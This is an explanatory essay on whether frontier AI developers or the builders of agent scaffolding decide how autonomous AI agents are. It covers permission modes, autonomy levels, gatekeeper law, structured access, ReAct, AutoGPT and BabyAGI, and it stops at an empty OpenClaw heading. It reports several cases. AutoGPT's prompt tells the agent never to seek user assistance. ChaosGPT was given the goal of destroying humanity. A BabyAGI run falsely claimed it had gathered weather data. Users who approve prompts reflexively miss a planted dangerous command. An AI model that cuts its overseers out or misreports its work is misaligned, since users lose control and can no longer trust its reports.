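# Who decides how autonomous AI agents are: a few frontier developers or the many who build on their models

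## What an AI agent is made of and who controls each part

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal that a person has given it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. For example, an agent given the receipts from a business trip can read each photograph, pull out the vendor and the amount, and file the claim in the company's expense system. Businesses began adopting agents in earnest in late 2023, mainly for writing software and answering customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its study of agents in use that there is no agreed definition of an agent.

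Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps, and people disagree about who should set it. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest current capability. A limit they could enforce would apply to every agent that runs on their models, so they are the obvious candidates to set one. But a model needs other parts before it can act, and other people often add and control those parts.

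### The parts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. An account of who controls an agent should also list the permission settings separately, because the person who changes them is often not the person who wrote the rest.

The model is a very large set of trained parameters that turns input, mostly text, into output. By itself, it cannot open a mailbox or delete a file. The company that trains it largely determines what it can do and also shapes how it tends to behave. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for pausing in ambiguous situations, so some of that restraint is present in any product built on Claude.

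Around the model sits the scaffolding, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. Engineers also call this a harness. (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, keep "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for additions such as memory, but many writers treat the words as synonyms.)

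A tool is an operation that the scaffolding makes available to the model, such as searching a calendar or running a command. Without tools, Claude could read the hotel receipt but not file it. A credential is the password or key that gives the operation access to somebody's account.

The permission mode determines which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has several modes. In manual mode, the agent waits for approval before most file edits, commands and network connections. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews these actions instead and blocks those that go beyond the request or look as if hostile text prompted them. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all the checks.

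Another part is the environment where the agent runs, such as a company laptop, a rented server, or a sealed container with no network access. It determines which files and systems the agent can reach, and so how much damage a mistake can do.

Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, divides an agent into eight layers and lists the decisions required at each. The model is one layer. The decisions that most directly affect autonomy fall in the others, so a developer that supplies only the model makes none of them. They cover what starts a run, who can interrupt it, how many steps the loop may take, which credentials the tools have, and under what conditions a proposed action is carried out.

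### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The Codex program on the user's machine assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders it may write to and when to ask permission, and a description of the current folder, followed by the request itself. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs.

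The model's output is a request for a tool call, in this case a command that would print the README file. The model has only produced text, so nothing has happened yet on the user's machine. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The model's next output may be another tool call, and a single turn can contain hundreds of them. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user.

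In this exchange, OpenAI's server writes the system message, which is the highest-priority part of the prompt, and the software on the user's side supplies the tools and instructions. The user can also point Codex at a different server that accepts requests in the same format. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, covers only its own command tool. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere need their own limits.

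If an agent has an approval step, it ordinarily happens on the client's side, after the model requests an action and before the software executes it. A company that serves the model over a network receives the reported result of the last step and the request for the next one, but it does not directly observe whether a person clicked "yes" in between. Codex sends a description of its approval rules along with the prompt, but other developers' scaffolding need not. Whoever runs the server can still end a run by declining to respond, because the agent cannot continue without another response from the model.

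### Five levels, and what they leave out

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. The paper keeps the model, the tools and the computer the same, gives the agent one request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022), and varies only the user's role.

- Level 1, operator. The user plans and drives. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. Microsoft Copilot is their example.
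- Level 2, collaborator. Both sides draft the plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but comes back for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can ask for changes, though not necessarily seize the controls.
- Level 4, approver. The agent turns to the user only when it hits an obstacle, needs a login, or is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues put Devin, a commercial coding agent, here.
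- Level 5, observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that does sums in the background all day has high autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the range of actions that an agent's tools allow, so the agent doing sums has hardly any agency.

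The claim holds for strong models, which a designer can always restrict, but it is weaker for weak models, which nobody can usefully leave to work alone on a hard task. Ability therefore limits how much autonomy is worth giving an agent, and design determines how much it has within that limit. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning autonomy levels mixes ability and design. An evaluator lets the agent work alone, awards level 5 if it succeeds, and otherwise adds human help until it does. An agent with no approval steps would miss level 5 if it failed its task, even though nothing restrains it.

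Ability has its own measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Reid and colleagues reproduce the 80% version of the best-known series, from the research organisation METR. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a professional two hours. The horizon is not the time the agent itself spends working. It also changes with the success rate (the same model's 50% horizon is longer), so it means little unless the rate is given. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, where a program can check the answer. Agents do worse in law and long-range planning, where answers can't be checked this way.

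A time horizon also doesn't measure how long people let an agent run. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own users, the longest unsupervised sessions had passed forty minutes. Experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often when something looked odd. People using the same product chose different amounts of autonomy, as the separability claim would predict.

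An agent's level of autonomy in practice can also differ from its level on paper, since a user who approves everything is effectively an observer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless. But when Anthropic had a research vendor slip one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it, and the share fell to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

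In Feng and colleagues' paper, the "developer" who makes the design decision they describe is whoever builds the agent. That may be OpenAI or Anthropic, but it may equally be a three-person firm that has never trained a model.

### Four routes from model to user

How much a frontier developer controls depends on how its model reaches the user. The developer can sell its own finished agent, such as Claude Code. It can sell access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It can also let a cloud company resell the model, or publish the weights (the model's trained parameters) for anyone to download.

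| Route | Who can change the model | Who can change the scaffolding | Who sets permissions | Who can see or stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party product | The developer | The developer; users add tools and instructions | The developer sets the default; users and their employers can change it | The user; the developer, at its servers |
| API | The developer; the customer picks from its list | The customer, or whoever wrote the framework that the customer uses | The customer | The customer sees everything; the developer sees requests and can refuse them |
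| Cloud reseller | The developer; the cloud company decides what to stock | The customer, or the cloud company if it sells the agent tooling too | The customer | The customer; the cloud company at its service; the developer's view depends on its terms with the reseller |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever holds a copy | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, and any company that hosts the machine |

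The table is simplified. On every route, the owners of outside services that an agent uses, such as a bank or a mail provider, can lock it out. A company that sees a request also may not store it. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI processes a customer's requests without storing their content, as Bolin explains, which leaves little to examine afterwards.

Routes can overlap. A customer may run Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffolding, on a Claude model served by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic still writes the program and its default settings.

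Anthropic chooses Claude Code's default level of autonomy, which applies to everyone who doesn't change it. Originally, the program asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan, including those that run through the cloud companies. A user can switch back with a keystroke, an employer's administrator can remove auto mode for the whole organisation, and Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers.

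Programmers who build their own agents with Anthropic's kit get less of this ready-made. Their agents start in Manual mode unless they choose another, and Anthropic's software refuses any action that needs approval until the programmer supplies a rule or function that grants it. The programmer's rules then help decide whether each tool call goes ahead.

### One model, three email agents

Take a bookshop owner who wants help with customers' emails, and suppose that the same Claude model does the writing throughout.

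She begins with Claude's desktop app. Anthropic lets users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, and she marks sending as needing approval. The model writes the drafts, and she reads each one before clicking to approve it. Anthropic designed the setting, but if she had chosen "always allow", the same model would have sent the same drafts without her.

Business picks up, and she pays a contractor to write a small program on the API. Each new email now starts a run. The program has the password to the shop's mailbox and gives the model a tool that sends replies without approval, so customers see them before anyone at the shop does. The contractor made the agent more autonomous by adding the trigger, supplying the password and leaving out an approval step. She could have done much the same herself with one of the agent builders that large software companies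 sell to businesses. The model is no more capable than it was last week. Feng and colleagues would now place this agent at level 5, with very little agency, since it can only read and answer mail.

Finally she installs OpenClaw on a computer in her spare room and leaves it on. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that connects to more than twenty messaging services, and Liu classes it as a long-running local program. Its creators designed it to run continuously, but she chose to give it access to the mailbox, the browser and her files. A company's risk or compliance department might have objected, but Reid and colleagues point out that consumers approve their own use of such agents. As long as OpenClaw sends its requests to Claude, Anthropic can refuse them. If she replaces Claude with an open-weight model on the same computer, no model developer can refuse the requests, though her mail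 provider can still close the account.

Arguments about cases like hers tend to confuse who decides an agent's autonomy now with whom a law or a contract could make responsible for deciding it. Here the people deciding are the owner, then her contractor, then the owner again together with OpenClaw's developers. Anthropic chose none of the contractor's settings, but every automated reply depends on a response from its servers, so a rule could at least try to make Anthropic responsible for the decision. When the agent runs on downloaded weights in the spare room, a rule is about the hardest to enforce because it would have to bind the same person who decides everything.

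## The case for leaving the decision to a few developers

Suppose a government wanted a person to read every email that an AI agent drafts for a business. To get the bookshop to comply, it would have to reach the owner, her contractor and the programmers behind OpenClaw, and then start again with the next business. If most such agents send their requests to the same few companies, the government could persuade or monitor those companies instead. A court could also hold one of them liable, and that company would be able to pay the damages.

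A change to the model also spreads automatically to every business whose software calls that model, as Claude's trained caution does. How much this helps depends on how many agents run on a few companies' models.

### Thirty agents and the models beneath them

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents thirty agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues listed 95 candidates using research queries to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compared the list with other agent directories, and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. They then applied three sets of criteria.

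- Agency. The agent had to reach at least level 2 (collaborator) on the five-level scale of autonomy, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer as well as talk, and cope with varied and loosely specified tasks.
- Impact. It needed 10,000 internet searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub if it was open-source. Failing that, its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several transparency and safety initiatives.
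- Practicality. The public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming.

The thirty that passed were twelve chat assistants with tools, five agents that operate a browser or a device, and thirteen platforms for automating business work. Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its models, its approval steps and any outside testing. The same person handled a given field for all thirty, and another annotator checked the entries. The annotators used public documents and some demos, and did not test how the agents behave. Companies had four weeks to send corrections, but few sent any of substance.

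Almost all of the agents, they found, rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make. This finding mainly describes agents from outside China, since Chinese developers run their own models and five of the thirty agents come from companies incorporated there. Ten of the other twenty-five are products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves, so it is unsurprising that they use those companies' models. The remaining fifteen are stronger evidence of dependence, because they include agents from Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. Companies of that size could presumably afford to train a frontier model, but they mostly pay to use other companies' models.

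Nine of the thirty products, though, let the customer choose among model providers, so a business that dislikes OpenAI's rules can choose Claude instead. For those nine products, no single developer is a chokepoint, meaning a point of passage that one party controls and others cannot easily go around. The three developers together might be one if they adopted the same rule.

The Index also excludes specialised agents, agents that companies build for internal use, and the frameworks that programmers use to build their own, so the contractor's program for the bookshop would not have qualified. It therefore cannot show what share of all agents depends on the three families. The agents it omits may well be the ones whose builders have the freest choice of model. It also stops at 31 December 2025, and its thirty agents do not include OpenClaw, which drew wide attention in 2026.

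Advocates of developer control can also use the Index to argue that frontier developers know the most about the risks. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as its guardrails, known incidents and third-party testing, and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight, and the large AI companies reported most thoroughly overall. For Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity that works at levels 4 and 5, they found no agent-specific safety evaluation and no outside testing. A company can test without publishing, and a long safety report doesn't make a product safe, but frontier developers have the most visible practice at judging how far an agent can safely act alone.

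### When a gatekeeper can enforce a rule

Legal scholars have long asked when the law should make one party police another. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, took up the case of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Such people can disrupt the fraud by withholding their cooperation, and gatekeeper liability penalises them if they cooperate anyway. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies the idea to the internet and reproduces Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it, which come to this:

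1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers, who have to put up with the gatekeeper's checks.

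A stranger who rents a model under a false name to break into a hospital's network meets the first condition, since the police may never find him. The bookshop owner doesn't meet it, because she has broken no obvious rule by letting an agent answer emails without reading them herself, and a customer it misleads knows where the shop is and can complain or sue. Kraakman's scheme applies only when somebody is breaking a rule, so lawmakers would first have to say how far an agent may act alone. There would also have to be some reason to think that penalties on the people who run agents were not enough. The argument so far leaves open whether any law sets such a limit on agents.

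The second condition concerns developers' motives, which are mixed. They would lose customers after a scandal. But they charge by the token, a small unit of text, so they earn more from an agent that works through the night than from one that stops to ask. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, a 2001 article about investment banks, accountants and law firms, Partnoy argues that a rational gatekeeper weighs the short-term gain from vouching for a bad client against the long-term damage to its reputation; the gain will sometimes be larger.

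If AI developers face the same temptation, the second condition holds, but it then supports putting a legal duty on developers rather than leaving the matter to their judgement. Somebody who trusts developers to choose well therefore cannot also rely on that condition. The products developers sell and the defaults they set are the evidence of which way their incentives push.

The third condition is the hardest for a model API to meet, because a refusal has to work even on a customer who can go elsewhere. Someone turned away by one developer can try the other two or download an open-weight model. Zittrain's history includes the similar case of Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. It lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, and he judges that its defeat had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such software. The newest file-sharing networks often had no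 central service to shut down, and a person running downloaded weights at home is in much the same position as those networks' users. Whether the condition can be met therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and on how much of the difference good scaffolding can make up. If the gap is wide, a joint refusal by three companies would stop the most capable agents for as long as the gap lasted.

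On detection, Kraakman distinguished bouncers from chaperones. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, while a chaperone has a deep, continuing relationship with the client and monitors what the client does. A model developer is well placed to be a bouncer because it can check a customer's identity and close an account.

To set the right degree of autonomy for each customer, a developer would have to supervise each one closely. It would need to know what the agent is for, which accounts it can access, and whether anyone reads its drafts. Anthropic could tell from the list of tools in the prompt that the bookshop's agent can send mail, but not whether the owner approves each message. How much a developer can infer from the requests alone, and how much effort that takes, are empirical questions. A developer that infers badly may restrict the bookshop along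 with the spammer.

Lawyers who write about gatekeepers are wary of making them liable for others' wrongdoing. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such liability difficult or even impossible to justify to policy makers who are reluctant to add liability, because its proponents have to show that it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than suing the wrongdoers or their companies. This is easier to show when the wrongdoers are anonymous attackers, who are hard to sue, than when they are shopkeepers.

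Another complication is that an agent may have to pass checks by the developer, the cloud company and the agent builder. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a *Virginia Law Review* article on securities fraud, finds that dividing the work among several gatekeepers leaves gaps, and proposes rules to make them cooperate. The agent market already seems to have this problem. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary of the Index, concludes that no single entity is clearly responsible along the chain from model provider to finished deployment. Advocates of developer control can also cite this finding, because assigning responsibility to the developer would at least make clear who has it.

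### Structured access

A developer can act as gatekeeper only while it keeps hold of the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that publishes the file gives away both, but one that runs the model on its own servers can keep the file and allow only certain uses of the tool.

Releasing a model with part of its code withheld doesn't give developers the same control. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either couldn't use the model or found a substitute for the missing code online and could use it fully.

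Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how much. They include lists of forbidden uses, caps on the number of requests, and tiered access, which offers a model or some of its abilities only to vetted customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from retraining the model to remove the limits or building a copy without them. Customers who have the weights can retrain the model on their own hardware, which is why Shevlane thinks the approach works much better through the cloud. Cloud access also lets the developer withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

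His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API. It shows how far such control can reach into other people's products. OpenAI did not want outside programmers to build open-ended chatbots on the model, though it seemed likely to accept one that answered only questions about mathematics. The programmer could keep the bot to its subject by placing each question in a template with sample answers and a sample refusal. OpenAI could read the prompts, so in theory it could notice if the bot became more open-ended than the programmer had promised. A comparable rule for agents might let the bookshop's program draft replies but not send them. But such a rule lasts only as long as the company wants it, and OpenAI released an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT, in 2022.

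Shevlane anticipates the objection that this approach concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing a model distributes power, because each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say over what anyone else does with it.

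He is right about what open release fails to give people, but that doesn't mean the developer should decide instead. Under his remedy, a government or an outside body makes the decision and the developer carries it out. His argument therefore supports enforcing limits at the developer's servers more than it supports letting the developer choose them.

### A model held back

Anthropic has since used this kind of control on its strongest models. On 7 April 2026 it published the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model for general use. Its reason, quoted in the National Law Review, was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had never before published a system card without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos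 Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Access went instead to organisations responsible for widely used software and infrastructure, to give their defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The National Law Review raises the possibility that the decision was partly a marketing ploy, but the head start would help defenders either way.

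Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. According to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also limited two successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, to small groups of vetted customers. Access to Mythos 5 was interrupted, and some US organisations regained it once their government approved.

Less than five months after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling a later model of the same class to the public and restricting only certain uses of it. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal website mythos.one, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has been generally available since 1 September 2026 and that Anthropic describes it as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to Claude Opus models. Mythos Preview itself remained with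 the Glasswing partners.

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview and which subjects Fable 5.1 can work on, but it did not limit autonomy itself. In April nobody outside the chosen group of partners could build an agent on Mythos Preview, even one that asked permission before every step. The partners had the model partly because it could find flaws by itself. A set of outside notes on the system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, says that Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block it. Customers can leave Fable 5.1 running unsupervised on a permitted task if the scaffolding allows it.

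Dangerous cyber skills and autonomy are harder to separate in the model than in the rules. Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, and that they came from general improvements "in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy here means the ability to work alone, which is much of what customers pay for. A developer that wanted to remove the dangerous skills from the model would probably have to give up some of that ability. Having the model refuse certain requests leaves the rest of the product as it was.

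### A missing ingredient

Critics of developer control object that a model is only one part of an agent, and its developer does not control what other people build with it. Staufer and colleagues give this objection some support. They argue that behaviour that matters for safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model, so a regulator who reads only the model's documentation may overestimate an agent's safety. In their account, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use the product. But when the software company HubSpot builds agents on OpenAI's models, HubSpot and its business customers decide most of what lies outside the model.

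On the matter of design, the critics are right. Anthropic cannot reach into the contractor's program to add an approval step.

An agent stops if any part it depends on is missing, and Anthropic can withhold the model's next response. This lets Anthropic set conditions for using the model. It could require a person to approve every payment and cut off customers who don't comply. OpenAI's conditions for GPT-3 worked in roughly this way, and they applied to products that others had built.

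How well the bargain works depends on the customer. A bank that has built its operations around one model has a lot to lose and will probably keep its word. The bookshop's contractor might promise an approval step and leave it out, and Anthropic would have trouble finding out. If it did, it could close the account, but that would stop all the shop's replies, including any the owner had read, when the aim was only for her to read them first.

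## The case that whoever writes the scaffolding decides

The contractor who built the bookshop's email agent needed little more than a loop, a password and a tool for sending replies. Critics of developer control base their case on how easy this is. The program that turns a chatbot into an agent can be very short, and free versions have been public since 2023. A company that offers only a chatbot through an API has therefore supplied the part of an agent that is hardest to make, and others can add the rest without the company's permission.

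Hobbyists have done this on a large scale twice, with AutoGPT and BabyAGI in the spring of 2023 and with OpenClaw from November 2025.

### Thought, action, observation

The loop that most agents use comes from research at Princeton and Google. Before *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model could write out its reasoning before answering, with no way to check its facts, or it could output a series of actions without a written plan. In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

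At each step *t*, an agent picks an action from a set *A* given its context *c*ₜ, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An item from *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. The program only adds it to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and the model can use it when choosing the next action.

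For factual questions, Yao and colleagues gave the model three commands: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. They also tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a task might be to examine a piece of paper under a desk lamp. The model completed 71% of 134 unseen games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that left out the thoughts. An older system trained on 100,000 expert examples for each type of task completed 37%. But on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model did slightly better when it reasoned without taking any actions (29.4%) than it did with ReAct (27.4%).

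In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt for Google's PaLM and did not retrain the model. PaLM was not open to the public, but they also tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3, where it worked better, and they published the code. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could then repeat that test.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" notes that a model connected to the outside world might look up private information or do something harmful, so its experiments confined the model to Wikipedia and a mock shopping site where it could not buy anything. These limits were part of the scaffolding, and anyone who writes their own scaffolding can leave them out.

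*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes why the method works. Based on experiments in ALFWorld, it attributes the method's success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, rather than to alternating thoughts with actions. If so, the thoughts matter less than Yao and colleagues believed. Either way, a chatbot becomes an agent through the rest of the loop, in which a program carries out the action the model chooses and reports the result.

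### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards put AutoGPT on GitHub on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He ran a company in Edinburgh that applied techniques from video games to other fields (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, which the program wrote into a prompt for GPT-4.

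*AutoGPT's Prompt* (Tebbs, 2023) reproduces a prompt for an agent called "Entrepreneur-GPT", whose goals are to increase its net worth, grow a Twitter account and run several businesses. The prompt includes the instruction "Your decisions must always be made independently without seeking user assistance." Part of the agent's autonomy came from that sentence, which anyone could edit.

A fuller version appears in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's user forum by a programmer who had spent a night working through the prompt by hand. It lists twenty commands, among them searching Google, reading web pages, writing and deleting files, running Python programs, sending tweets and starting further GPT agents. GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed format that software could read, with its reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and exactly one command. In simplified form, the program did this:

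```
memory = empty
repeat:
    prompt = role + goals + commands + relevant memories + recent steps
    reply  = ask_model(prompt)        # thoughts, then one command
    if reply.command is "task_complete": stop
    if continuous_mode is off:
        ask the user to approve reply.command; stop if refused
    result = run(reply.command)
    save reply and result in memory
```

In AutoGPT, as in Codex, only `ask_model` runs on OpenAI's servers, and the approval check runs on the user's computer. AutoGPT asked for approval by default, but a user could turn that off by adding `--continuous` to the start command. This option makes the user an observer on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues.

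In their user guide, AutoGPT's developers recommend against continuous mode and warn that the agent may run forever or do things its user would not have authorised. The guide, which came after the launch version, also describes a cap on the agent's number of steps and a restriction of its file access to one folder, both of which the user can remove.

AutoGPT's memory worked around a limit of GPT-4, which could take in only so much text at once (its context window). AutoGPT's prompt put the agent's short-term memory at about 4,000 words. LangChain, a company that makes reusable scaffolding for agents, explained that sending the model every earlier step was impractical in a long task. AutoGPT therefore stored the steps in a database searchable by meaning and retrieved those that seemed relevant.

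BabyAGI was even simpler. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture capitalist in Seattle who told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub. He described the idea on Twitter on 28 March and published the code on 2 April, a date that Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* records. The program was 140 lines long, of which 105 were code. It kept a queue of tasks and used three prompts in turn:

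1. The execution prompt asks the model to carry out the first task in the queue, given the overall objective and related earlier results.
2. The task-creation prompt gives the model that result and asks for new tasks that don't overlap with those still waiting.
3. The prioritisation prompt asks the model to put the queue in a better order.

The program then took the next task and began again, with no built-in end. AutoGPT chose one step at a time, whereas BabyAGI kept a plan and revised it. LangChain thought keeping a plan might help on long jobs, since it had noticed that one-step agents sometimes lost track of their objective.

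Nakajima's first version could not act on its answers. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program, includes a run whose objective is a weather report for San Francisco. The program had no tool for looking up the weather, but the model generated a false claim that it had gathered the data and gave a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, then a range of 60 to 70 in the next task. Two weeks after the release, Kahn reported that other developers had produced versions that could use the internet.

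Both projects spread quickly. AutoGPT had 100,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) by 21 April and BabyAGI had 12,000, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. A later count by the software index Ecosyste.ms gives AutoGPT about 178,000 stars and 46,000 forks, which are copies that other people can change. Stars show interest more than use, but the forks mean Richards could not have withdrawn the program.

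By 10 April somebody had used AutoGPT to create ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about people. Its creator only had to enter different goals and needed no approval from Richards or OpenAI. It presumably did so little harm because GPT-4 with a handful of internet tools was far from capable of achieving those goals.

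### Why the first agents mostly failed

The most familiar fault was getting stuck in a loop, which Yao and colleagues had already seen in ReAct. In a sample of ReAct's failures on Wikipedia questions, they found that 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. AutoGPT users met the same problem on longer tasks, where the agent might repeatedly attempt an earlier step once it had dropped out of the prompt. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited context window for agents that went "off the rails".

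Bad scaffolding made this worse. The forum programmer asked for a short story about flowers. GPT-4 searched for the meanings of different flowers, then started a second agent to think of an idea, but AutoGPT did not pass that agent the search results. Later GPT-4 wrote a Python program to choose among story ideas that already had ratings, a choice it could have made directly. AutoGPT also seemed to put each reply into the next prompt twice. The programmer removed the calls between agents and then needed about half as many calls to the model.

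The programmer's rewritten prompt also added a command for asking the user a question, which AutoGPT's prompt had ruled out. An outsider had made the agent less autonomous by editing its prompt, while the model, GPT-4, stayed the same.

GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. A 4,000-word prompt therefore cost about 16 cents, and fifty steps with prompts that long would cost about $8, not counting the model's replies. An agent stuck in a loop kept adding to the bill. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk, although he could also imagine agents that would be difficult to control.

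In 2023, taking the person out of the work usually made the result worse. *GAIA* (2023) is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools. People averaged 91% on it, while AutoGPT with GPT-4 averaged 5% and GPT-4 by itself 4%, in the results that *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) collects. GPT-4 reached 14.6% when a person picked its plugins (add-on tools) for each question. *GAIA* also reports that AutoGPT was slow, and concludes that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins gave the best results for the time spent.

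Software could remedy some of these faults. Weng's (2023) overview of agent design describes Reflexion, which stops a run when it takes too long or contains hallucinations and lets the agent reflect on what went wrong before starting again. But these remedies could not make GPT-4 much better at the work itself.

### What OpenAI did about AutoGPT

AutoGPT users needed a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI could object. It had earlier objected to customers building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. An agent told to start businesses and never ask for help was much more open-ended than a chatbot.

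AutoGPT nevertheless continued to run on OpenAI's models. Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023, and its later user guide still includes modes that use only GPT-3.5 or only GPT-4. OpenAI charged for every call and published a guide for programmers, *How to build a tool-using agent with LangChain*, which explains how to connect its models to outside tools. OpenAI evidently let AutoGPT continue, though none of this shows whether it considered restricting the program.

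A restriction would have been awkward to enforce. Each user supplied their own API key, so closing Richards's account would have stopped only Richards. OpenAI could have searched incoming requests for AutoGPT's distinctive prompt, but users could change the wording, as the forum programmer did within days.

Soon developers no longer had to write the loop themselves, because frameworks supplied it. LangChain's standard agent already followed ReAct, in which the model generates reasoning, picks a tool and receives the tool's output. A component called the AgentExecutor repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met. Within weeks of AutoGPT's release, LangChain had added versions of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and listed easy switching between model providers as one of the benefits. *AutoGen* (2023) describes another early framework, which uses one agent to make decisions and another to carry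 them out, so that programmers can reuse the first for new tasks.

Switching models was already practical. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran AutoGPT-style agents on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and the open-weight model Vicuna. When a framework lets builders swap models, a developer that refuses a customer removes only one of that customer's options.

### OpenClaw

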